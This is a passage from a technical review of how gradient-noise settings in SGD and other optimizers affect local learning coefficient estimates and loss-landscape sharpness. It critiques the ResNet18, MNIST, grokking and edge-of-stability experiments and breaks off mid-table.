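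Lau and colleagues used the 95% confidence intervals built into the plotting library Seaborn, which resamples the runs and measures how much their average varies. With only five runs, these intervals are probably too narrow. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the intervals are about 63% as wide as the standard ones for a sample of five, and they contain the true average about 85% of the time. A small gap between two intervals on the plot is therefore weak evidence of a difference, especially at settings where removing chains left fewer than five estimates.

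The momentum sweep uses ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.9, but most of the information about noise comes from the top few. Raising momentum from 0 to 0.1 increases the noise scale by 11%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. Neighbouring curves should therefore be hard to separate at low momentum. If the LLC estimate falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of the noise scale, the last step in the sweep has as much effect as the first five steps together.

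The order of the runs at the late checkpoints, where most have fitted the training data, is a better test of the claim than their order early in training. Early on, the runs may have learned different amounts and, as Cai points out, the right baseline loss is ambiguous while the network is still changing.

### Learning rate and the length of training

Every run in the learning-rate sweep took 30,000 steps, but runs at higher learning rates trained more, as measured by training distance (steps times effective learning rate). This distance is 150 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 6,000 at 0.2, the highest rate. Both the training distance and the noise scale are therefore forty times as large at 0.2 as at 0.005.

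The noise and the distance the parameters travel during training could both lower the LLC. In Larsson's model, for example, longer training lets the parameters drift further towards more degenerate points. The sweep would show the expected trend even if the noise had the same effect in every run and only the distance differed.

Comparing checkpoints at equal distance would help separate the two. A distance of 200 corresponds to 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 4,000 at 0.05, 2,000 at 0.1 and 1,000 at 0.2, and Lau and colleagues estimated the coefficient at all four of these checkpoints. But by then the fastest run has made only about ten passes through the data, which may be too early for a fair comparison. Comparisons at larger distances leave out the slowest runs, which never get that far. A cleaner sweep would run the low learning rates for more steps.

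A larger learning rate can also change the endpoint without any gradient noise. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) finds that gradient descent departs from the smooth path it approximates because its steps are finite. To leading order, the steps act like an extra penalty on steep slopes, and the penalty grows with the learning rate. The paper trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the same five learning rates and the same batch size of 512. At larger learning rates, the paper's measure of the slope is typically lower and test accuracy is higher, both taken at the point of highest test accuracy.

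*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to random batches, where the penalty has two parts:

penalty ≈ (η/4)·‖∇L‖² + (η/(4B))·Γ

Here Γ measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ from their average. The first part depends on the learning rate alone and is also present in full-batch training. The second part comes from gradient noise and depends on η/B. The paper finds that different batch sizes reach the same test accuracy when η/B is the same, as long as the batches are not too large. For very large batches, the first part dominates and test accuracy no longer matches.

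The learning rate affects both parts of the penalty, but the batch size affects only the second, so the learning-rate sweep alone can't separate the effects of the two parts. If the LLC estimate responded more to doubling the learning rate than to halving the batch size, after allowing for training distance, the first part would be a likely reason.

### Batch size and the number of passes

The batch-size sweep has a different imbalance. All its runs have a training distance of 1,000, because the learning rate and the number of steps are fixed, but runs with larger batches make more passes through the 50,000 training images. Over 100,000 steps, a batch size of 16 gives 32 passes and a batch size of 1,024 gives 2,048, which is 64 times as many.

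This could lower the estimate for small-batch runs that had not finished learning the training set. A network that has learned less may have a lower LLC for that reason, even if small batches do not favor degenerate solutions among networks that fit equally well. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so the comparison is sound for those, but it is doubtful for any run that still had a substantial loss.

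Giving every run the same number of passes through the data would not isolate the effect of batch size, because the batch-16 run would take 64 times as many steps as the batch-1,024 run and, at the same learning rate, travel 64 times as far. This comparison also can't be made between these two extremes with the existing checkpoints, because the batch-1,024 run completes 32 passes after about 1,560 steps and its first estimate comes at step 2,500.

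Training for equal steps is the better of the two designs for studying gradient noise because it keeps the training distance the same. The additional passes over the data matter only because averaging over more examples makes each gradient more accurate, which is the effect the sweep is meant to measure. The batch-size sweep is therefore stronger evidence than the other two sweeps that noise itself lowers the estimate.

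The standard ResNet18 uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network by their average and spread over the current batch, so the output for one photograph depends on the others in its batch. These averages vary more between batches of 16 images than between batches of 1,024, so a small batch adds noise to the network's computation as well as to the gradient. The noise scale doesn't include this extra noise. Repeating the sweeps on a network without batch normalization would show how much it matters.

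Besides *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Lau and colleagues modelled their sweeps on *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022), which measures geometric complexity, or how strongly a network's output varies with its input. That paper's learning-rate sweep used the same learning rates, batch size and number of steps, but three runs per setting instead of five. Its batch-size sweep used a learning rate of 0.2, whereas Lau and colleagues used 0.01. Their batch-size results therefore come from training with much less SGD noise, although the repeat with momentum 0.9 raises the effective learning rate to 0.1.

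These earlier experiments make the effect of the settings on ResNet18 more credible, but the LLC sweeps themselves have no known independent replication.

### Momentum and the effective learning rate

The momentum sweep holds the nominal learning rate at 0.05, so raising momentum from 0 to 0.9 raises the effective learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 and the training distance from 1,000 to 10,000. Under the noise-scale account, this is another learning-rate sweep. It also fails to separate the effect of more noise from the effect of more training, and it adds little evidence about momentum itself.

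To isolate the effect of momentum, one would lower the learning rate as momentum rises, keeping the effective learning rate fixed. *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023) did this when measuring the test accuracy of several architectures trained on CIFAR-100 without weight decay or a learning-rate schedule. Test accuracy still rose with momentum, which the paper attributes to a stronger implicit penalty on steep slopes.

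That result counts against the simple prediction that momentum matters only through the effective learning rate. It need not conflict with the matching accuracies that Smith, Elsen and De found with and without momentum. They tuned the learning rate separately for each, so the best accuracies could match even if accuracies at a given effective learning rate differ. Neither experiment measured the LLC. If the LLC estimate follows test accuracy in the heavy-ball experiments, it should fall with momentum even at a fixed effective learning rate.

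The same paper also shows why a constant learning rate matters, using an experiment that cut the rate tenfold partway through training ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The cut weakened the implicit penalty for both optimizers, because the penalty is proportional to the learning rate, but the momentum runs still had slightly higher test accuracy near convergence. The paper suggests that the early, noisier phase had already moved these runs towards flatter regions.

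In the LLC sweeps, each run keeps the same learning rate to the end, so the noisier endpoints may sit further above the bottom of their basins. The sweeps do not show how much of the difference in LLC estimates would remain if the noise were reduced. Training every run a little longer at the same small learning rate before estimating the LLC would show this.

It would also bring the networks closer to ordinary practice. The plotted test accuracies stay below about 0.8, whereas common recipes for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which use data augmentation and a decaying learning rate, reach well over 0.9. Noise could affect the LLC differently in those networks.

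### Comparing runs with the same noise scale

The three sweeps overlap in noise scale, η/(B(1 − μ)), so comparing them can show whether noise scale predicts the LLC estimate. The table arranges the settings by noise scale.

| Noise scale (×10⁻⁵) | Learning-rate sweep | Batch-size sweep | Momentum sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.005 | 1,024 | |
| 1.95 | 0.01 | 512 | |
| 3.9 | | 256 | |
| 7.8 | | 128 | |
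| 9.8 | 0.05 | | 0 |
| 10.9, 12.2, 14.0 | | | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 15.6 | | 64 | |
| 16.3 | | | 0.4 |
| 19.5 | 0.1 | | 0.5 |
| 24.4 | | | 0.6 |
| 31.3 | | 32 | |
| 32.6 | | | 0.7 |
| 39.1 | 0.2 | | |
| 48.8 | | | 0.8 |
| 62.5 | | 16 | |
| 97.7 | | | 0.9 |

Two of these coincidences repeat the same experiment. The learning-rate and batch-size sweeps both include a learning rate of 0.01 with a batch size of 512 and no momentum, and the learning-rate and momentum sweeps both include a learning rate of 0.05 with the same batch size and no momentum. Each pair of estimates should agree after the same number of training steps, apart from random variation and, in the first pair, slightly different sampler chain lengths (3,000 steps against 2,500). Any larger disagreement would show how far one can trust comparisons between sweeps.

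Other settings share a noise scale but reach it differently. A fair comparison also needs the same training distance and the same number of passes. Including the repeats with momentum 0.9, many pairs meet all these conditions exactly. Here are four of them:

| Noise scale (×10⁻⁵) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | learning rate 0.005, batch 512, no momentum, step 30,000 | learning rate 0.01, batch 1,024, no momentum, step 15,000 |
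| 9.8 | learning rate 0.05, batch 512, no momentum, step 30,000 | learning rate 0.005, batch 512, momentum 0.9, step 30,000 |
| 19.5 | learning rate 0.1, batch 512, no momentum, step 20,000 | learning rate 0.05, batch 512, momentum 0.5, step 20,000 |
| 39.1 | learning rate 0.2, batch 512, no momentum, step 30,000 | learning rate 0.01, batch 256, momentum 0.9, step 60,000 |

Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at all eight checkpoints, but they studied each factor separately and did not report these comparisons. They therefore did not test whether the noise scale determines the LLC estimate, although their runs contain the necessary data.

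The second and third pairs are the most useful. The two runs in each pair have the same batch size, number of steps, sampler settings and effective learning rate, and differ only in the step size and momentum that produce that rate. Equal estimates would support the noise-scale account, while a lower estimate for the run with more momentum would agree with the heavy-ball results on test accuracy.

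### L2 regularization

Lau and colleagues also ran two sweeps over the strength of L2 regularization, holding learning rate, batch size and momentum fixed within each. They added a penalty, α‖w‖², which discourages large weights, and tried six values of α from 0 to 0.1. One sweep used a learning rate of 0.0005 with momentum 0.9 for 15,000 steps, and the other used 0.001 without momentum for 50,000 steps, both with a batch size of 512. In both sweeps, stronger regularization gave a lower LLC estimate.

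This shows that the estimate responds when training deliberately favours simpler networks, which is some reassurance about what it measures. A low estimate does not by itself indicate gradient noise, since the noise scale is the same for every run within each L2 sweep.

The penalties are very strong. Their gradient is 2αw, so the nonzero values of α correspond to weight-decay coefficients between 0.02 and 0.2, whereas 0.0005 is common for networks of this kind. In the sweep with momentum, the largest penalty acting alone would shrink a weight by a factor of about three million over training. Any weight without an opposing gradient from the data would be close to zero, and many neurons could stop contributing to the network's output, so a fall in the LLC would be unsurprising.

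The estimates for regularized runs have a problem, however, because training minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus the penalty, while the sampler uses the cross-entropy alone. A regularized run therefore generally doesn't end at a minimum of the sampled loss. When training converges, the gradients of the cross-entropy and the penalty cancel, so the cross-entropy still decreases in the direction of larger weights.

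If α is 0.05 and the squared length of the weight vector is 10, making every weight 1% larger would lower the cross-entropy by about 0.01. This would reduce the LLC estimate by about 46 if the sampler moves that far. The reduction tends to grow with α, although stronger regularization also shrinks the weights. Part of the fall in these sweeps could therefore come from the mismatch between the two losses.

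The plotted training loss evidently includes the penalty, so it can't show how well the regularized networks fit the data. The loss axes extend to 300 in the sweep with momentum and 600 in the one without, far above the cross-entropy of 2.30 for uniform guessing. If the penalty makes a network fit less well, that could itself lower the LLC. Estimating the LLC with the penalty included in the sampler's loss, and reporting the cross-entropy separately, would distinguish these explanations.

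## Other networks and other optimizers

The ResNet18 sweeps cover one architecture and one dataset. Researchers have also estimated the LLC for smaller image classifiers, networks that learn modular arithmetic, and transformers, but most of these experiments vary something other than SGD noise. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, whose porous-medium theory of SGD appeared earlier, came closest to repeating the sweeps.

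### Learning rate and batch size on MNIST

Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 5,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum, and compared SGD with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient.

Under SGD, they found relatively little correlation between the final LLC estimate and the learning rate, which conflicts with the ResNet18 results. The estimate did correlate with the batch size, but they attribute this to the estimator rather than the networks. They report how momentum relates to the spectral dimension (how much of the low-loss region SGD can reach), but not how it relates to the LLC.

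They don't explain how the estimator could produce a correlation with batch size, but the factor nβ is one possibility. Some implementations take n to be the number of examples in a batch instead of the whole training set, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) does. With β = 1/log n, nβ is then about 15 for a batch of 64 and 46 for a batch of 256. If the sampler ran long enough, the average rise in loss would shrink to compensate. In a short chain, the distance from the endpoint depends mostly on the noise the sampler adds, so the loss would rise by a similar amount in both cases. The estimate would then be up to three times higher for the larger batch.

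If the sampler used the same batch size as training, this error would make estimates lower for smaller batches, which is also the predicted effect of noise. The ResNet18 sweeps avoid this problem because Lau and colleagues used a sampler batch size of 2,048 for every network.

The weak correlation with learning rate is harder to explain as random variation between runs. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also trained 50 copies of one network that differed only in their initial weights. The LLC estimates ranged from 18.4 to 23.8, with a mean of 21.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With that much variation, five runs per setting would be enough to detect a difference of about 7% between two settings.

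But the weak correlation doesn't rule out an effect of learning rate. Across the SGD runs with varied settings, the estimates had a standard deviation of 11.8 around a mean of 12.5, so something other than the initial weights changed them a lot. If the correlation pools runs with different batch sizes, variation due to batch size could hide the effect. Comparing learning rates separately at each batch size would avoid this.

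The sampler may also have missed some differences. Hennick and De Baerdemacker used one chain of 400 draws and kept them all, including those from before the loss had levelled off. Keeping those early draws lowers the estimates. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each chain.

In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They discarded the runs that didn't converge and found that the LLC estimates for the rest were concentrated at low values. All 500 networks had the same learning rate (0.01) and batch size (128), so the experiment can't show whether more noise lowers the LLC. It is also weak evidence that SGD tends toward degenerate solutions, because the estimates would be distributed the same way if most of the available solutions had a low LLC.

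They then compared the SGD solutions with samples from the Bayesian posterior. The SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than the posterior samples did, but the two distributions nearly matched after a correction based on the theory. This agreement is less independent than it looks, because they chose the correction's length scale by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD solutions, and they started the posterior sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest LLC.

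### Entropy-SGD

Lau and colleagues compared SGD with entropy-SGD, a variant designed to find wide regions of low loss. Instead of minimizing the loss at w, entropy-SGD minimizes

F(w) = −log ∫ exp( −nL(w′) − (γ/2)‖w′ − w‖² ) dw′

The local free energy at w is low when many parameters near w have low loss. Entropy-SGD estimates it by sampling around the current parameters, much as the LLC estimator does.

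Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using either SGD or entropy-SGD. Both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 512. Training lasted 200 passes through the data, chosen so that the error rate on the training images would fall below 0.01%, or fewer than six of the 60,000 images. Over 80 repetitions, entropy-SGD gave lower LLC estimates than SGD.

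All the estimates were on the order of 1,000, although the network has 1,863,690 parameters and a non-degenerate minimum would have an LLC of about 932,000. With β = 1/log n, an estimate of 1,000 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.18, much less than in the ResNet18 sweeps. The estimates varied little between repetitions, so the difference between optimizers is unlikely to be due to chance.

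The result is a useful check on the estimator, because an optimizer that seeks large low-loss regions should end at a lower LLC. It doesn't isolate the effect of gradient noise, because the nominal noise scale was the same for both optimizers, and entropy-SGD differs from SGD in its objective as well as in the extra noise from its sampling.

### Natural gradient descent

Natural gradient descent (NGD) rescales the gradient using the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, used the update

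w ← w − η(F + κI)⁻¹g

where g is the batch gradient, I is the identity matrix and κ is a smoothing constant that keeps the inverse from becoming too large. Along a direction where F has eigenvalue f, this multiplies the gradient by 1/(f + κ). With κ = 0.01, for example, it shrinks the gradient tenfold where f is 10 and enlarges it about 91 times where f is 0.001. NGD therefore takes relatively large steps in flat directions, and Saghir and colleagues expected this to drive it away from degenerate solutions.

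The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. In fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers, NGD gave higher LLC estimates than SGD across a range of sizes. The main comparison used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01.

Less smoothing (a smaller κ) also gave higher estimates. As κ grows, NGD approaches plain SGD with a learning rate of η/κ, so reducing κ strengthens the rescaling and makes the steps larger. If larger and noisier steps always lowered the LLC, less smoothing would have lowered the estimates, so the direction of the steps evidently matters as well as their size.

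This fits poorly with the argument that treats gradient noise as thermal noise. Near a minimum where F is both the curvature and the covariance of a single example's gradient, a short calculation shows that NGD without smoothing settles into the thermal distribution exp(−nβL), with nβ = 2B/η. Plain SGD spreads equally in every direction. So NGD fits the thermal picture better within a basin, yet it ended at a higher LLC. The calculation doesn't cover movement between basins, so it doesn't show that the thermal argument fails there.

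### Raising the learning rate partway through training

Saghir and colleagues also trained a network with SGD until its LLC estimate stabilized, then continued one copy with SGD and another with NGD. The estimate often rose under NGD, while under SGD it stayed steady or rose more slowly. On MNIST, a higher NGD learning rate made the estimate rise faster and level off at a higher value. Raising the learning rate of SGD had the opposite effect in Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 sweeps.

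To check whether larger steps alone could explain the rise, Saghir and colleagues raised the SGD learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² at the split. The estimate did not rise, but the training and validation losses dropped sharply. They conclude that NGD raises the LLC through the direction of its steps, not their size. Step size does not seem to raise the LLC under SGD, but the effect of the NGD learning rate suggests that it matters once the gradient has been rescaled.

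This check is only partial evidence about noise. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold at a fixed batch size also raises the noise scale a hundredfold, so if the noise claim is right, the estimate should fall. An estimate that does not rise may have fallen, but it may also have stayed the same.

The drop in loss makes the result harder to interpret, because further learning could raise the LLC while extra noise lowered it, leaving the estimate roughly unchanged. A stable LLC estimate had suggested that training was nearly finished, but the loss could still fall a lot at the higher learning rate. A better test would first train the network until its loss stopped improving at both learning rates, then compare a copy at 10⁻⁴ with one at 10⁻² over the same training distance.

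### Adam

In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's MNIST experiments, the final LLC estimate averaged 3.1 for Adam and 12.5 for SGD. Adam's lower estimate may be surprising, because NGD raised the estimate, and Adam also rescales the gradient and is sometimes described as an approximation to NGD.

However, the Adam networks had lower average test accuracy, at 90.4% against 94.1%. If some had learned less, that alone could lower their LLC. The Adam estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.8, nearly twice their mean. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether Adam tends to find more degenerate solutions among networks that fit the data equally well.

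A noise sweep with Adam would need a different noise scale from one with SGD. When gradient noise is much larger than the true gradient, Adam divides each step by a number roughly proportional to 1/√B. The random part of the step is then about η at any batch size, while the systematic part is proportional to η√B. Over a fixed systematic distance, the accumulated variance is therefore proportional to η/√B, not η/B as in SGD, so quadrupling the batch size would halve the variance rather than quarter it.

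Adam averages past gradients, while SGD with momentum sums them, so a momentum sweep like the one on ResNet18 should show little or no change in the LLC if it is run with Adam.

### Measurements during training

Some networks fit their training examples early but do well on new ones only much later, a delay called grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracks the estimated LLC during grokking in networks that learn to add modulo a prime number. The estimate rose to a peak while the network did well only on its training examples, then fell as the network generalized. With the sampler settings held fixed, higher learning rates gave lower peaks and shorter delays.

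The direction of the effect agrees with the noise claim, but a lower peak doesn't imply a lower LLC at the end. The timing of the measurements could also explain part of the effect. The baseline setup has a checkpoint every 100 passes, or about 900 steps, and a run with ten times the learning rate moves roughly ten times as far between checkpoints. Its LLC could peak between two checkpoints and so not be measured at its highest.

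The paper also gives a reason to doubt that noise would change the final LLC. For a typical solution that generalizes, the theoretical LLC is K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units and p is the prime. With p = 53, this is 79 per hidden unit at any learning rate. More noise could lower the LLC only by moving the network to a less typical solution, such as one where some units have died or become duplicates. Losing ten units this way would lower the LLC by 790.

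In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) proposed that the time a network takes to grok depends on its change in free energy and on an effective temperature set by the learning rate, batch size and other settings. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and free energy was only weakly related to the time they took. A second experiment with 60 small networks was inconclusive. Lakkapragada didn't vary the learning rate or batch size to test the role of temperature.

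Batch size was the main variable in an experiment on critical periods, the early stretches of training when bad data does lasting damage. The networks trained first on blurred CIFAR-10 images and then on sharp ones, and they never fully recovered if the switch came too late. According to the temperature argument, smaller batches should extend the critical period, because noisier training can still move a network from a solution suited to blurred images to one suited to sharp images.

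The critical period ended between passes 80 and 100 with a batch size of 128, and between passes 120 and 160 with a batch size of 64. Smaller batches mean more steps per pass, so the difference is larger in steps, at roughly 31,000 to 39,000 for the larger batch and 94,000 to 125,000 for the smaller. The end of the period was less clear with a batch size of 256.

This supports the idea that noise helps networks move between solutions, but it doesn't show that noisier training ends at a lower LLC. The estimates indicated only loosely when the period ended, and they are hard to compare across batch sizes because the estimation code changed between runs.

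### Transformers

No known study has tested how optimizer noise affects the final LLC of transformers, the networks behind current language models, or of networks trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. Most LLC research on transformers tracks the estimate during a single training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that changes in the estimate coincide with known stages of development, but that researchers have so far matched the two only after training.

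Lau and colleagues trained ten copies of a two-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters, using a version of Adam with weight decay. The final estimates were similar across runs, which shows that the estimator gives repeatable results on a transformer. All ten runs used the same learning rate and batch size, so the experiment doesn't show how noise affects the estimates.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker took three language models already trained on short stories, continued training them with both SGD and Adam, and got nearly equal LLC estimates, such as 32.00 and 32.05 for the smallest. The continued training lasted only 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which for plain SGD is a training distance of 0.01. The agreement probably reflects the shared starting points more than any similarity between the optimizers.

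Language models may be a good place to look for an effect of noise late in training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that the loss landscape first flattens and training then enters a phase governed by noise. A sweep could start several runs from the same checkpoint in that later phase, so that all of them begin having learned the same amount, and vary the batch size while keeping the learning rate and number of steps fixed.

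### The studies compared

Only the ResNet18 sweeps and the MNIST experiments vary the noise in SGD and report the LLC of the finished networks. Their results for the learning rate conflict, and the MNIST experiments don't establish whether batch size affects the network or only the estimate.

| Study | Factor varied | Network and task | Effect on the LLC estimate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Learning rate, batch size, momentum | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Lower with more noise | 5 per setting |
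| Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Learning rate | Fully connected, MNIST | Little correlation | Not given |
| Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Batch size | Fully connected, MNIST | Correlated, but attributed to the estimator | Not given |
| Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Adam instead of SGD | Fully connected, MNIST | Lower on average, with lower test accuracy | Not given |
| Lau and colleagues | Entropy-SGD instead of SGD | Fully connected, MNIST | Lower | 80 |
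| Saghir and colleagues | NGD instead of SGD | Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Higher | Not given |
| Saghir and colleagues | SGD learning rate raised during training | Fully connected, image classification | No rise | Not given |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* | Learning rate | Two-layer, modular addition | Lower peak during training | Not given |
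| Critical-period experiment | Batch size | Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | No reliable comparison | Not given |

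## Sharpness at the same endpoints

Years before Lau and colleagues ran their sweeps, researchers knew that noisier SGD ends where the loss has lower curvature. The lower LLC estimates could simply restate that finding, since perturbing a network raises its loss less when the curvature is low. They add new information only if the LLC can change independently of sharpness. Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and sometimes its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

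### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST at learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Networks trained at a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size ended with a lower largest eigenvalue and higher validation accuracy. Most of them fitted almost all the training images, so incomplete training is unlikely to explain these differences.

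Their theory treats the end of training as noise in a quadratic bowl whose lowest loss is zero. If the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian H, the average loss is

average loss = (η/4B) · Tr(H)

With a trace of 1,000, the average loss is 0.025 at η/B = 0.0001 and 0.25 at η/B = 0.001. If the noisier run also has a loss of 0.025, its trace must be 100. The formula alone doesn't predict flatter endpoints, because more noise could instead raise the loss and leave the trace unchanged.

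The ratio rule also has limits. Jastrzębski and colleagues multiplied a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50 by the same factor. With 45,000 training images, validation accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 90.0% at a factor of nine, but to 88.6% at a factor of fifteen. With 12,000 images, the three figures were 83.0%, 81.4% and 77.5%.

The settings affect curvature throughout training as well as at the end. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018) tracked the largest eigenvalues in two image classifiers and an LSTM. The eigenvalues grew at first, and they peaked earlier and at a lower value when the learning rate was higher or the batch smaller.

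### Why full-batch descent stays near 2/η

The current explanation starts with a limit on stability. Along a direction where the loss is ½hx², with curvature h, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so x shrinks only if h is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is 200. A curvature of 150 multiplies x by −0.5, so the steps overshoot the minimum but shrink. A curvature of 210 multiplies x by −1.1, so each overshoot is larger than the last.

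Unlike a quadratic, a neural network's loss has different curvature in different places, so the curvature can change during training. In full-batch training, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian usually rises to 2/η and then hovers just above it while the loss keeps falling. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) named this regime and found that large-batch SGD behaves similarly.

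Damian and colleagues (2023) explained why training doesn't diverge there. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, build on that explanation. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the largest eigenvalue minus 2/η. Approximately,

x ← −(1 + ηy)x,  y ← y + η(p − qx²/2)

Here p is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the curvature, and q measures how strongly oscillation lowers it. Oscillation lowers curvature because a network bouncing between the walls of a valley has a lower loss where the valley is wider. In the loss ½hx², where the curvature h can also change, the slope with respect to h is x²/2, so descent reduces h whenever x is not zero.

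The result is a cycle. While x is small, the curvature rises. Once it passes 2/η, the oscillations grow until x² exceeds 2p/q, and then the curvature falls. When it drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the curvature starts to rise again.

### Why small batches hold it lower

Gradient noise keeps x moving even when the curvature is below 2/η. If the noise along the sharpest direction has variance σ², the average of x² changes at each step to (1 + ηy)² times its old value plus η²σ². For the curvature to stay steady, the average of x² must equal 2p/q. The two conditions hold together only if y is negative, with

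gap below 2/η ≈ ηqσ²/(4p)

Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, the gap should be proportional to η/B if p and q stay the same. Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error, no momentum and a learning rate of 0.01. The largest eigenvalue levelled off at these values:

| Network | Batch size | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh units | 50 | 190.8 |
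| Fully connected, tanh units | 1,000 | 207.4 |
| Fully connected, tanh units | all 5,000 | 207.8 |
| Convolutional | 50 | about 131 |
| Convolutional | all 5,000 | about 202 |

A batch size of 50 lowered sharpness by 8% in the first network and 35% in the second. In the fully connected network, the difference in sharpness from full-batch training shrank roughly as 1/B^1.27, where B is the batch size, slightly faster than the theory predicts.

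Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, give a different reason for the gap, which is that the curvature itself varies from batch to batch. Suppose the curvature along one direction has mean h and variance rh² across batches. The average of x² then shrinks only if

h(1 + r) < 2/η

If only one training example in eleven has any curvature along this direction, then r = 10/B. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on h is then 198 for a batch of 1,000 and 100 for a batch of 10. When r is large, the limit is approximately B/(5η), so it depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as in the older finding. When r is small, the limit is approximately 2/η, regardless of batch size.

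Andreyev and Beneventano find that in real networks, Batch Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there, whatever the batch size. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on those with larger gradients. The largest eigenvalue of the full-loss Hessian levels off below 2/η, and at lower values for smaller batches.

To test whether Batch Sharpness marks a stability limit, one experiment raised the learning rate or shrank the batch partway through training. The loss spiked only when Batch Sharpness exceeded the new limit. The largest eigenvalue was below both the old and new limits, so it would not have predicted the spikes.

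Neither account gives a general formula for sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano found no fixed power law relating the gap to batch size, and the plateau also depended on the architecture, the scale of the initial weights and the number of training images. In their experiments, adding Gaussian noise to full-batch descent didn't hold down the largest eigenvalue when the noise was equally strong in all directions or independent between parameters. This result doesn't decide between the accounts, because such noise may put little variance along the sharpest direction. But it suggests that models with equal noise in every direction, such as Larsson's, miss part of the effect of small batches.

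These results imply that the limit on curvature during stable training varied widely in the ResNet18 sweeps. Across the learning-rate sweep, 2/η falls from 400 to 10. It stays at 200 across the batch-size sweep, but smaller batches should keep the largest eigenvalue further below that value. If the LLC estimates depend on curvature, lower curvature could therefore explain the direction of both LLC trends.

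But the stability limit only sets a maximum for sharpness, and the ResNet18 runs may have ended far below it. They used cross-entropy loss, whose curvature shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident. For a two-class prediction with probability p, the curvature with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Runs that trained further may therefore have ended flatter because their predictions were more confident. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reports one cross-entropy run with a batch size of 8 in which sharpness began to fall when training accuracy was only 66%, so confidence is probably not the only cause.

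### Momentum reverses direction

In full-batch descent, momentum raises the stability limit from 2/η to 2(1 + μ)/η, because part of each overshoot cancels the next. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, find the opposite effect in small batches. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, mainly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, and measured where Batch Sharpness levelled off:

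| Batches | Plateau of Batch Sharpness | At η = 0.01, μ = 0 | At η = 0.01, μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (16 or fewer of 8,000 images) | 2(1 − μ)/η | 200 | 20 |
| Large | 2(1 + μ)/η | 200 | 380 |

The largest eigenvalue follows the same reversal, so raising momentum leads to flatter regions when batches are small and permits sharper ones when they are large. In one fully connected network trained with batch size 16, learning rate 0.01 and momentum 0.9, the eigenvalue ended at about 12.8.

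With small batches, only the effective learning rate seems to matter for sharpness. At a batch size of 4, SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 reached about the same largest eigenvalue as SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9. But the two runs ended far apart in parameter space and made different predictions on test images, so two endpoints can match in sharpness without being the same solution. Different batch orders can also separate runs, so the distance alone doesn't show that momentum finds a different kind of solution.

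Between the extremes lies a broad transition. For one direction, Andreyev and colleagues derive a stability limit that covers the whole range. In terms of r, the relative variance of the curvature, it is

h < (2/η) / [ 1/(1 + μ) + r/(1 − μ) ]

At a learning rate of 0.05, as in the ResNet18 momentum sweep, the formula gives:

| Relative variance r | μ = 0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full batch) | 40 | 60 | 76 |
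| 0.1 | 36 | 46 | 26 |
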